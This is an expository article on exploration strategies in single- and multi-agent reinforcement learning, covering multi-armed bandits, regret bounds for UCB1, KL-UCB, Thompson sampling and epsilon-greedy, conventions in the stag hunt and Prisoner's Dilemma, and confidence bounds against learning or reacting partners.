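# Exploration, exploitation and confidence bounds in multi-agent reinforcement learning

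## Bandits, games and conventions: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do by acting and receiving numerical rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at once and each one's reward depends partly on what the others do, as when rival shops use pricing programs to sell to the same customers. Every agent has to divide its time between exploration, trying actions to learn their value, and exploitation, choosing the action that currently looks best. Researchers understand this balance well for a single agent. In a group, one agent's exploration changes the rewards the others learn from, so it may affect how the whole group ends up behaving.

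### One learner: the multi-armed bandit

The simplest model of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown odds. In each round the learner picks one action (an "arm") and sees only that action's reward. For example, a newcomer to a town who eats lunch every day at one of two cafés faces a bandit problem. Suppose lunches average 6 points out of 10 at café A and 7 at café B, with some variation from day to day, and the newcomer does not know these averages.

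The first lunch at café A scores 6, and the first at café B, on a bad day, scores 4. A diner who always returns to the café with the better record then keeps going to A and never learns that the 4 was misleading. A diner who tosses a coin every day learns that B is better, but still eats about half of all lunches at A.

Regret measures the cost of both habits. It is the reward lost by not having played the best fixed action, or another stated benchmark, from the start. If μ* is the average reward of the best action, then after T rounds

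regret = T × μ* − (expected total reward over the T rounds).

Each lunch at A adds one point of regret, so after 200 working days a diner who always eats there has about 200 points of regret, and one who tosses a coin each day has about 100. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of days. A good rule explores less as evidence builds up, and its regret per day shrinks towards zero. Upper-confidence-bound rules, for instance, add a bonus to each action's average reward and pick the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the action is tried more often.

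All this assumes that choosing an arm does not change the arms. B's cooking is the same whether or not the newcomer eats there.

Most reinforcement learning problems also have states, meaning that an action affects the situation in which the agent finds itself next as well as the reward it gets now. The agent then keeps an estimate, the Q-value Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard update, known as Q-learning. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent sets

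Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much later rewards count. With a single state and no future to consider, the rule shrinks to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a)). A diner who rates A at 6, uses α = 0.1 and has a lunch worth 8 revises the rating to 6.2.

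Claus and Boutilier (1998) use this one-state version in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. They point out that a single learner's estimates converge to the true values under any exploration rule, as long as it keeps trying every action and lowers α slowly enough. The rule affects only how much reward the learner gives up along the way. When other learners are present, the rule can also affect the final estimates.

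### Several learners: matrix games

A matrix game extends the bandit to more than one player. All players choose an action at the same time, each from a short list, and a table gives every player's payoff for each combination of actions, called a joint action. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still give every player a low payoff. Two games will serve as running examples.

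The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a deer if everyone stays at his post, but any of them may leave to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives a two-person version with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

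Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are Nash equilibria. A player whose partner hunts stag gets 4 by joining in and 3 by leaving; a player whose partner hunts hare gets 3 by doing the same and nothing by waiting alone for a deer. The better choice therefore depends on what the player believes about the other. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, then hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is better only when p exceeds 3/4. Skyrms notes that a player who thinks the partner equally likely to do either will hunt hare, and that reaching the better equilibrium takes a measure of trust. (Game theorists say that hare is risk-dominant here, and stag payoff-dominant.)

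In the Prisoner's Dilemma the trouble lies elsewhere. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, use it as a model of two competing sellers. Each can set a high price, H, which is the cooperative action as far as the sellers are concerned, or a low price, L, which undercuts the rival:

| | Other plays H | Other plays L |
|---|---|---|
| **Play H** | β, β | 0, 1 |
| **Play L** | 1, 0 | γ, γ |

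with 1 > β > γ > 0. Take β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3. Against a partner who plays H, playing L earns 1 instead of 0.6. Against a partner who plays L, it earns 0.3 instead of 0. L is better in both cases, so (L, L) is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off at (H, H). Beliefs about the partner make no difference, and neither does trust.

Many treatments also require β to be above one half, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. With β = 0.4, for example, taking turns would earn each of them 0.5 on average. Douglas et al. drop the condition because their agents know nothing about the other player's moves and could not learn to take turns anyway.

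A description of a multi-agent problem must also specify what each agent can observe. Claus and Boutilier distinguish two kinds of learner. An independent learner records its own action and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In the stag hunt, it keeps two estimates, one for stag and one for hare. A joint-action learner observes everyone's actions and keeps four estimates, one for each pair of actions. To choose an action, it also needs a belief about what its partner will do next, which Claus and Boutilier base on the frequencies of the partner's past actions.

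The independent learner is harder to reason about because its estimate for stag is an average over whatever its partner was doing, and the partner is learning and experimenting too. Claus and Boutilier illustrate this with a game in which two agents each earn 10 if their actions match and 0 if they do not. If both explore by choosing uniformly at random, each agent's estimates for both actions settle near 5, so neither action looks better. With the same game and the same information, Claus and Boutilier also tried softmax exploration, in which the odds of choosing an action rise with its estimated value, and gradually reduced the randomness. The independent learners then coordinated, ending on each of the two matching pairs in about half of the trials.

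### Conventions

Two agents that have settled on one of the matching pairs have something like a convention. The standard account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Convention* (1969), he wanted to explain how people can keep to a common practice, such as speaking a language or driving on one side of the road, without ever having agreed on it. He started with the coordination problem, a situation in which the parties' interests largely coincide and more than one combination of actions would suit them all.

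Lewis asks more of these combinations than that they be Nash equilibria. In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would have been better off if any one person had acted differently, whether that person is oneself or someone else. The equilibrium is "proper" if each person strictly prefers it to whatever he could have reached by changing his own action. A coordination problem has at least two proper coordination equilibria. In his first definition, a regularity in the behaviour of a population in some recurring situation is then a convention if

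- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to it;
- everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity is a proper coordination equilibrium in it.

A convention of this kind sustains itself because people who have seen others conform expect them to conform again, which gives each of them a reason to conform too.

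Mutual stag hunting passes the test because I get 3 instead of 4 if I leave the hunt, and 0 if my partner leaves. Lewis uses Rousseau's hunters as an example and adds that always splitting up to catch rabbits is also a convention, though a poorer one. In the table above, a player at "hare, hare" who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0, and a partner's switch leaves the player's payoff at 3.

Lewis later tightened his definition of a convention: everyone must also prefer that the others conform, there must be an alternative regularity that would meet the same conditions, and all of this must be common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Seumas Miller objected that hare hunting no longer counts as a convention, since a hare hunter does not care what the other player does.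 If hare hunting was the only alternative to stag hunting, then stag hunting does not count either, so Miller would drop the requirement of an alternative. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have criticized the common-knowledge clause.

The first definition is more useful for learning agents, but it needs loosening, because an independent learner ignores its partner's existence and so has no expectations about it. Its value estimates, near 4 for stag and near 3 for hare, lead it to act as if it expected its partner to hunt stag. In this looser sense, a convention is one of several possible equilibria that a group keeps to because each member expects the others to, or acts as though it did. A cooperative convention gives every member a higher payoff than the alternative the group could have settled on. Mutual stag is cooperative because both hunters get more than they would from mutual hare.

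Mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not a convention in any of these senses. It is not even an equilibrium, because each player can raise their payoff from β to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but Lewis would not call it a convention, because each player would prefer the other to switch to H. The game also has no other equilibrium that the group could have chosen instead.

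Cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can become one when the game is repeated. Skyrms uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the lone cooperator gets 1. After each round there is a 0.6 chance of another. He allows two strategies, which are to always defect, or to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. Two conditional cooperators expect a total of 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 each. A permanent defector who meets one of them gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 7. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, as is mutual defection, which gives each player an expected total of 5, so the repeated game is a stag hunt. Conditional cooperation requires players to see what their partner did and respond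 to it, which an independent learner that records only its own actions and rewards cannot do.

Conventions are also in tension with exploration, because an agent that explores for ever never stops reconsidering how to act. Boutilier (1996), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, follows Lewis in wanting agents to reach a common understanding and then stop reconsidering, partly because constant relearning takes a lot of effort and partly because a run of bad luck can move them out of a good equilibrium.

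### How exploration can decide the outcome

Suppose two independent learners play the stag hunt with the payoffs above, and both try stag, then hare, then keep to the action with the higher average. They both record 4 in round one and 3 in round two, so they hunt stag together from then on. If the same agents instead choose by coin toss for the first hundred rounds and then keep to the action with the higher average, each hunts stag about fifty times and finds its partner there in about half of those rounds. Stag then averages about 2 and hare exactly 3, so both end up hunting hare.

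The same exploration plans also lead to different outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, agents that try the same action at the same time record average payoffs of 0.6 for H (cooperate) and 0.3 for L (defect), so they keep cooperating. Agents that choose by independent coin tosses record about 0.3 for H and 0.65 for L, so they defect.

Agents that moved in step reached a convention in the stag hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the two games reward a lone deviation differently. Suppose the agents have played the cooperative action together eleven times and the other action together once, and then one of them tries the other action alone. In the stag hunt, that agent earns 3, less than its average of 4 for stag, so it goes back to stag. Its partner's average for stag falls to 44/12, or about 3.7, which is still above 3, so the partner keeps playing stag.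 In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lone defector earns 1. This raises its average for L, the uncooperative action, from 0.3 to 0.65, above its average of 0.6 for H, the cooperative one, so it defects again.

These are toy plans with noiseless payoffs, and real exploration rules are subtler. Douglas and colleagues nevertheless prove a similar contrast for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of a deterministic rule, one whose history completely determines its choices, always end in mutual cooperation, while agents that never stop exploring at random never do in the long run. The theorems and experiments on multi-agent exploration have to show whether the way agents explore changes the pattern they end in, and by how much when there are more agents, noisier rewards and games with many steps.

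## How an upper confidence bound chooses what to try

The diner who stays with café A after one bad lunch at café B treats one score as being as reliable as fifty. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule avoids this mistake by rating each action at the highest average reward that is plausible given the evidence so far. An action with few trials gets a rating well above its observed average, because a few trials are compatible with a wide range of averages. Trying the action then either confirms the rating or lowers it. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

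### From Hoeffding's inequality to UCB1

To make "plausible" precise, we need a limit on how far an average can stray from the truth. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 (café scores divided by ten, say), that an arm's true mean reward is μ, and that the learner has pulled the arm n times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the average of those n rewards falls short of μ by c or more:

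P(average ≤ μ − c) ≤ e^(−2nc²).

The chance of overshooting μ by c or more has the same limit. A learner can therefore choose a tolerable error probability first and solve for c. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, chose t^(−4), where t is the number of rounds so far. Setting e^(−2nc²) equal to t^(−4) gives 2nc² = 4 ln t, and so

c = √(2 ln t / n).

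The UCB1 rule first plays each arm once. In every later round, it picks the arm for which the average reward plus √(2 ln t / n) is largest, where t is the total number of plays so far and n is the number of times that arm has been played.

Suppose that after 100 rounds arm 1 has an average of 0.6 from 80 pulls and arm 2 an average of 0.5 from 20 pulls. Since ln 100 is about 4.605, the bonuses are √(9.21/80) ≈ 0.34 and √(9.21/20) ≈ 0.68. Arm 1 scores 0.94 and arm 2 scores 1.18, so UCB1 pulls arm 2 although its average is lower. (No arm can have a true mean of 1.18, but only the ranking of the scores matters.) If arm 2 continues to average 0.5, UCB1 pulls it 29 times in a row before arm 1 has the higher score. The bonus of an arm that isn't being pulled keeps rising because ln t keeps growing, so UCB1 never permanently stops pulling any arm, however low its average.

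### Why the regret grows only logarithmically

Let Δ be a worse arm's gap, the difference between the best arm's mean and its own. If UCB1 picks the worse arm in some round, at least one of these statements must be true:

- the best arm's average lies below its true mean by at least its bonus;
- the worse arm's average lies above its true mean by at least its bonus;
- the worse arm's bonus is still larger than Δ/2.

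If all three were false, the best arm's score would exceed its true mean and the worse arm's score would not exceed that same mean, so UCB1 would have picked the best arm.

The error probability t^(−4) makes the first two events rare. The learner does not fix the pull counts in advance, so the proof adds up the probabilities over every possible pair of counts, and there are fewer than t² pairs in round t. The total is at most 2t^(−2) in round t, which sums to π²/3, or about 3.3, over all rounds. The bonus condition fails once √(2 ln T / n) ≤ Δ/2, that is, once n reaches 8 ln T / Δ². UCB1 therefore pulls the worse arm, on average, at most

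8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

times in T rounds. Each of those pulls costs Δ, so adding up over all the worse arms gives

regret ≤ Σ (8 ln T / Δ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ.

*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that the argument carries over to most optimistic rules. If the estimates stay within their confidence bounds with high probability, two short lemmas that involve no probability complete the proof.

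The bound holds at every T but is very loose when T is small. For the two cafés the gap is 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so 8 ln T / Δ² is 800 ln T, which exceeds the number of lunches until about the 7,100th. UCB1 does better than this guarantee. If every lunch scored exactly its café's average, UCB1 would send the diner to café A about 70 times in 200 days, for about 70 points of regret, compared with 100 for the coin-tosser. It still explores a lot because the constant 2 makes the bonus wider than necessary.

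Later work uses a smaller bonus. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses √(3 ln t / 2n), which reduces the constant in the regret bound from 8 to 6. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) proves that with a bonus of √((ln t + 3 ln ln t) / 2n), the main term in the number of pulls is ln T / (2Δ²), a sixteenth of the original. The paper recommends dropping the ln ln t term in practice, and the diner then visits café A about 50 times in 200 days.

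### The Lai–Robbins bound and KL-UCB

No sensible rule can beat the logarithm. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that if a rule's regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem of a given class, then in the long run the rule must pull each worse arm at least ln T / D times. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell the worse arm's rewards from the best arm's. When rewards are either 0 or 1, with means p and q, it is

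d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Each pull of the worse arm yields, on average, d units of evidence that it is not as good as the best arm. A learner that stops pulling an arm after collecting much less than ln T units runs a risk well above 1/T of rejecting an arm that is actually the best, and that mistake can reduce its total reward by an amount proportional to T.

For arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, d(0.8, 0.9) is about 0.044, so the lower bound is 22.5 ln T pulls of the worse arm. The narrower UCB bonus guarantees at most about 50 ln T such pulls, and the original UCB1 guarantees at most 800 ln T.

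KL-UCB closes the gap by building d into the score. An arm's score is the largest q for which

n × d(average, q) ≤ ln t,

with an extra 3 ln ln t on the right in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same width whatever the average is, whereas d takes account of the fact that 0-or-1 rewards with an average near 0 or 1 cannot vary much. In the worked choice above, KL-UCB scores arm 1 at about 0.75 and arm 2 at about 0.80. It also picks arm 2, but returns to arm 1 after about a dozen pulls instead of 29.

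Garivier and Cappé proved that KL-UCB's regret, divided by ln T, is in the limit at most the sum of Δ/d over the worse arms. For 0-or-1 rewards this sum equals the Lai–Robbins lower bound, so no rule has a better long-run rate. The guarantee also holds for other rewards between 0 and 1, and it is never worse than UCB's because d(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) points out that UCB is KL-UCB with 2(p − q)² in place of d.

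In their 50,000 simulated runs with the 0.9 and 0.8 arms, KL-UCB pulled the worse arm fewer than 22.5 ln T times on average. This is possible because the Lai–Robbins bound applies only in the limit of large T, so it may reveal little about short runs. The averages also included a few runs in which the best arm did badly at the start while the other did well, and the learner then pulled the best arm too rarely to have much chance of noticing its error. These runs were so rare, and lost so much reward, that results from 1,000 simulations or fewer were unreliable.

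### What the lowest worst-case regret costs

The bounds so far describe regret on a fixed problem as T grows. We can also judge a rule by its regret at a given T on whichever problem is worst for it. The worst problems have a moderate gap, because mistakes add little regret when the gap is tiny and are easy to detect when it is large. With two arms, UCB1's regret is at most ΔT and at most about 8 ln T / Δ. These two bounds are equal when Δ = √(8 ln T / T), so UCB1's regret is never much more than √(8T ln T). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls UCB a no-regret algorithm, a term from online learning meaning that its average regret per round tends to zero.

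With K arms and T rounds, UCB1's worst-case regret is of order √(KT ln T), while the best possible is of order √(KT). MOSS was the first rule to achieve the optimal order. Its bonus for an arm tried n times is √(max(0, ln(T/(Kn))) / n), so an arm gets no bonus once it has been tried T/K times, an even share of the rounds. Until recently, MOSS and its relatives looked like clear improvements on UCB1 in worst-case regret.

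Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, studied whether the number of times a rule pulls each arm settles around a predictable value as T grows. It does for UCB1 but not for MOSS, KL-UCB++ and seven other rules with optimal worst-case regret, so statisticians cannot rely on standard confidence intervals when they analyze data those rules collect. They left open whether another rule could have both predictable pull counts and optimal worst-case regret.

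Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, proved that no rule can have both optimal regret and stable pull counts. Let R be a rule's worst-case regret over T rounds and S the worst-case standard deviation of an arm's pull count across runs. For any rule whose regret per round tends to zero, R × S is at least of order T^(3/2). A rule with optimal regret, of order √T, must therefore have S of order T, the largest order possible. The argument starts from two identical arms, each with an expected T/2 pulls by symmetry. Low regret requires the worse arm's expected count to fall steeply as soon as a small gap opens. But the learner cannot tell a small gap from a slightly larger one, so in some runs it behaves as if the gap were larger, which makes its pull counts vary widely across runs.

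UCB1's regret exceeds the optimum only by a factor of √(ln T), so the same inequality implies that its worst-case spread is at least of order T/√(ln T). Its pull counts are predictable in the limit, but they approach it very slowly. Chen and Lu's rule, UCB-f, replaces √(ln t) in the bonus with an adjustable function. A faster-growing function increases exploration and regret and makes the counts steadier.

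Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that the trade-off holds at every T larger than K, not just in very long runs. Their inequality applies to any rule whose worst-case regret is at most a sixteenth of the largest possible, and its constant does not depend on K or T. They also built a modified UCB rule that comes within a factor of ln K of the inequality. The rule scores each arm by the lowest upper bound the arm has had so far, plus a term that shrinks with every pull.

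Chen and Lu illustrate the variation with Thompson sampling, a randomised rule, on two identical arms that each give a reward half the time. Over 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds, the number of pulls of the first arm covered almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. This doesn't affect the expected reward of a learner on its own, since the arms are equally good. But an agent that learns by playing against it faces an opponent that behaves differently in each run.

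### Rival rules

**Epsilon-greedy** plays the arm with the best average, except that with probability ε it draws an arm at random. If ε is constant, each of the K arms gets at least a fraction ε/K of the rounds however much the agent has learned, so regret grows in proportion to T. With ε = 0.1, the diner eats at café A on at least one day in twenty. Over 200 days that minimum adds up to only 10 points of regret, far less than UCB1's 70 or so, because regret that grows linearly at a low rate can stay below logarithmic regret for a long time. A diner with bad luck early on can lose much more than the minimum.

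The obvious fix is to shrink ε over time. Auer and colleagues set ε to cK/(d²t) in round t, capped at 1, and proved that regret grows logarithmically if the constant c is large enough (above 5, for example). However, d must be no larger than the gap in mean reward between the best arm and the runner-up, which the agent does not know. With two arms, c = 6 and d = 0.1, the agent chooses entirely at random for the first 1,200 rounds.

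Auer and colleagues compared the rules on seven problems. Decaying epsilon-greedy with the best setting nearly always beat the UCB rules, but its results usually worsened quickly when the setting was not well chosen. It also did poorly on some problems with many inferior arms, because its random draws pick bad arms as often as promising ones. A variant of UCB1 that estimates each arm's variance came close to the performance of well-tuned epsilon-greedy in most cases without such tuning, but Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

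An explore-then-commit rule tries the arms in turn, then plays the apparent best one for the rest of the time. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, compared such rules with UCB-type rules for two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. When the gap Δ is unknown, the best explore-then-commit rule, which uses the data to decide when to stop exploring, has regret of about 4 ln T / Δ, while UCB-type rules achieve 2 ln T / Δ. When the gap is known, the regrets are ln T / Δ and ln T / (2Δ), and a rule that fixes the length of exploration beforehand has regret 4 ln T / Δ. Committing doubles the regret because the learner cannot switch arms if the chosen one starts to do badly. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) derives the same limits and notes that they depend on sampling the arms evenly before committing.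 Without that condition, a UCB rule that never stops exploring would also count as explore-then-commit.

**Softmax exploration** picks arm i with probability proportional to e^(average/τ), where τ is the temperature. As τ approaches 0 it becomes greedy, and as τ grows without limit it becomes uniformly random. With averages of 0.6 and 0.5 and τ = 0.1, it picks the second arm 27% of the time, whether that arm's average comes from 20 pulls or 2,000. A fixed temperature gives every arm a fixed minimum share of the pulls, so regret grows linearly, as it does with a constant ε.

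*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) showed that lowering the temperature τ over time does not fully solve the problem. Even if the agent's averages were exactly right, η = 1/τ would have to grow about as fast as ln t / Δ to keep the regret logarithmic, where Δ is the gap between the arms. But if η exceeds 2 ln t from the start, some problems produce linear regret. In one example, a safe arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and a slightly better arm gives either 0 or 1. If the better arm's first pull gives 0, its chance of another trial drops so quickly that, in a fixed share of runs, the agent never goes back to it. For any gap below one half, ln t / Δ is larger than 2 ln t, so a temperature that falls fast enough to stop wasting pulls also falls too fast to be safe. The paper repairs the rule by adding random noise to each arm's average in proportion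 to 1/√n, so that arms with few pulls get more randomness.

**Thompson sampling**, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true mean. In each round it draws one value from every distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. If the worked example has 0-or-1 rewards and all means are equally likely beforehand, the rule picks arm 2 about one time in five. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the rule plays worse arms less often. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that the rule matches the Lai–Robbins rate for 0-or-1 rewards, a question that had been open since 1933. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved a worst-case regret bound of order √(KT ln T), the same as UCB1's.

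**Optimistic initial values** encourage exploration without a bonus. The agent starts every estimate at the highest possible reward and always plays the arm with the highest estimate, so each disappointing reward pushes it towards arms it has tried less. Suppose the diner starts both cafés at 10, uses a learning rate of 0.1 and gets exactly the average score at each visit, 6 at café A and 7 at café B. After 14 lunches at A, its rating is below 7. B's rating never falls that low, so from then on the diner eats only at B. With noisy lunches, however, a run of low scores can push B's rating below A's after the initial optimism has worn off, and the method has no growing ln t term, as UCB does, to make the diner try B again.

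### Adding states: UCB Q-learning

Random exploration can fail much more badly when actions also change the agent's situation. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a "combination lock". Each episode lasts H steps. In each of the first H/2 steps, only one of the A actions keeps the agent on the path to a reward, and any other rules the reward out for that episode. If all Q-values start at zero, epsilon-greedy Q-learning learns nothing until it happens to choose the right action H/2 times in a row. With 4 actions and 20 steps, the chance of this is about one in a million per episode.

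Their alternative adds a confidence bonus to Q-learning's update. Every Q-value starts at H, the largest total that an episode can pay when each step's reward is at most 1. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. After its t-th visit to state s with action a at step h, it receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and sets

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + V(s′) + b ],

with α = (H + 1)/(H + t) and b = c √(H³ L / t).

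V(s′) is the highest Q-value in s′ at the next step, capped at H. L is ln(SAT/p), for S states, T steps in total and a failure probability p, and c is a constant. On the first visit α equals 1, so the update completely replaces the optimistic starting value. The starting value therefore gets the agent to try each untried action, and the bonus drives further exploration.

The learning rate matters as much as the bonus. A plain average would use α = 1/t, which gives early visits, when V(s′) was still badly wrong, the same weight as later ones. With H = 10, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 0.01 under a plain average and 0.1 under Jin and colleagues' formula, which in effect uses roughly the last 1/H of the visits. An error at one step then grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H as it passes to the step before, so it grows by a factor of less than e, about 2.7, over H steps. With equal weights,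 the guarantee can worsen exponentially in H. The learning rate also explains the size of the bonus. Q-values range up to H, and an estimate based on about t/H visits has an error of around H × √(H/t), which is √(H³/t).

Regret against the best policy is at most of order √(H⁴SAT·L). A more elaborate bonus that tracks the variance of the next state's value improves this to about √(H³SAT) when T is large. No algorithm can do better than order √(H²SAT), so the simple rule is within a factor of about H of the best possible regret, and the variance-based one is within about √H.

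### Deterministic and random rules

In a bandit problem, the choice among these rules depends mostly on regret. In a game, it also matters whether a rule's choices depend on chance, because two copies of a deterministic rule act alike for as long as their histories match. Auer and colleagues describe their UCB rules as deterministic, meaning that the average rewards and pull counts determine the next choice. UCB1 therefore uses no randomness, even though it keeps exploring forever.

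The table sorts the rules into deterministic ones and two kinds that depend on chance. A greedy-in-the-limit rule explores at random early on and eventually plays only the best-looking action. A persistently random rule always gives every action at least a fixed positive probability.

| Rule | Regret on a fixed bandit problem | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, KL-UCB | grows like ln T | deterministic, apart from ties |
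| Explore-then-commit, arms in turn | grows like ln T if the data decide when to stop | deterministic, apart from ties |
| Optimistic initial values | no logarithmic guarantee | deterministic, apart from ties |
| Decaying epsilon-greedy | grows like ln T if tuned to the gap | greedy in the limit |
| Softmax, falling temperature | suboptimal for any steadily falling temperature | greedy in the limit |
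| Thompson sampling | grows like ln T | greedy in the limit if one arm is best |
| Constant epsilon-greedy | grows like T | persistently random |
| Softmax, fixed temperature | grows like T | persistently random |

Two entries depend on details. Explore-then-commit moves to the greedy-in-the-limit group if the agent explores by choosing arms at random instead of in turn. Thompson sampling settles on one arm only when that arm is better than the rest. If the arms are identical, its draws keep favouring different arms, as in Chen and Lu's simulation.

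A UCB rule can choose randomly only when arms tie. Garivier and Cappé let KL-UCB break ties in any way, including at random. Wang and colleagues' rule ranks the arms randomly before the first round and uses that ranking to break every tie. Two copies of a rule that receive identical rewards will choose the same arm in every round if they share a fixed ranking, but they can choose different arms at their first tie if their rankings differ.

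## Confidence bounds when the other players are learning too

A confidence bound describes a reward distribution that stays the same from one trial to the next. In a game, the reward for an action depends on what the other players do, which changes as they learn. The true value can then lie far outside the bound.

Suppose an independent learner in the stag hunt has tried each action 100 times over 200 rounds while its partner always hunted stag, and now starts to follow UCB1. The standard UCB1 bonus assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards here range from 0 to 4, so the bonus is four times as large, or 4 × √(2 ln 200 / 100) ≈ 1.3. The agent estimates stag at 4 and hare at 3, each plus or minus 1.3.

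If the partner switches permanently to hare, stag is worth 0, far below the bottom of the interval. The agent still hunts stag alone 28 more times before hare's score overtakes stag's. Its average for stag is then 3.1, still higher than hare's, so it soon hunts stag again. A longer record of cooperation makes the error last longer. The average drops to 3 only after one failed hunt for every three successful ones, so an agent with 10,000 successful hunts needs more than 3,300 failures to reach that point, although its interval extends only about 0.2 on either side of the average.

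Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent draws from one distribution, and the partner's switch replaced that distribution with another.

### Forgetting old rewards

One fix is to give old rewards less weight. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) studied bandits whose reward distributions stay fixed for a while and then jump at unknown times. Their sliding-window UCB averages each arm's rewards over the last τ rounds and adds a bonus proportional to √(ln min(t, τ) / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the arm was pulled within the window. They also analysed discounted UCB, an earlier proposal by Kocsis and Szepesvári, which keeps every reward but multiplies its weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each later round. With a window of 50 rounds, the stag hunter would discard every reward from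 its partner's cooperation within 50 rounds of the switch.

An agent that forgets old data has to keep re-exploring, which adds regret. Garivier and Moulines measure regret against a player who always knows which arm is currently best, and they prove that no rule can keep this regret below order √T when the distributions can jump. They also show that a rule with logarithmic regret on fixed bandits, such as UCB1, has much higher regret on some problems, of order at least T/ln T. Such a rule pulls an inferior arm only about ln T times in T rounds, so the arm can become the best one during the gaps of around T/ln T rounds between pulls without the learner noticing.

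Up to logarithmic factors, discounted UCB pulls a wrong arm at most about T(1 − γ) + Υ/(1 − γ) times, where Υ is the number of jumps. The first term comes from constant re-exploration and the second from reacting slowly after each jump. The best choice of γ brings the total to about √(ΥT), which is much less than T when jumps are rare. But a learning partner may shift a little in every round. Υ is then close to T, and so is the bound, which makes it uninformative because there are only T pulls in total.

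### Regret against an opponent who reacts

A rule that forgets old data also treats the partner's changes as unrelated to its own behaviour, and so does the usual definition of regret. External regret is the difference between the learner's reward and what the best single action would have earned against the moves the others actually made. If the others would have responded to that action with different moves, the comparison is misleading.

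In one Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, the learner's partner starts with H (cooperate) and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner who always plays L (defect) earns 1 in the first round and 0.3 in each later round. The learner's external regret is zero, because no fixed action would have earned more against the partner's actual moves, nearly all of which were L. But always playing H would have earned about twice as much, because the partner would have kept cooperating.

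Policy regret counts this loss. It compares the learner's reward with what the best fixed strategy would have earned if the opponent had been reacting to that strategy all along. Over 100 rounds against the copying partner, the two measures rank the strategies in opposite orders:

| Learner's play | Reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 30.7 | 0 | 29.3 |
| Always H | 60 | 40 | 0 |

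*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret from bandits and repeated games to Markov games and shows that low policy regret is often unattainable. No learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against an opponent with unlimited memory. The proof uses an opponent that remembers the learner's policy from the first episode. Skyrms's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates how this can happen. Its unforgiving cooperators defect permanently after one defection, so a learner that defects once to find out the payoff can never regain their cooperation.

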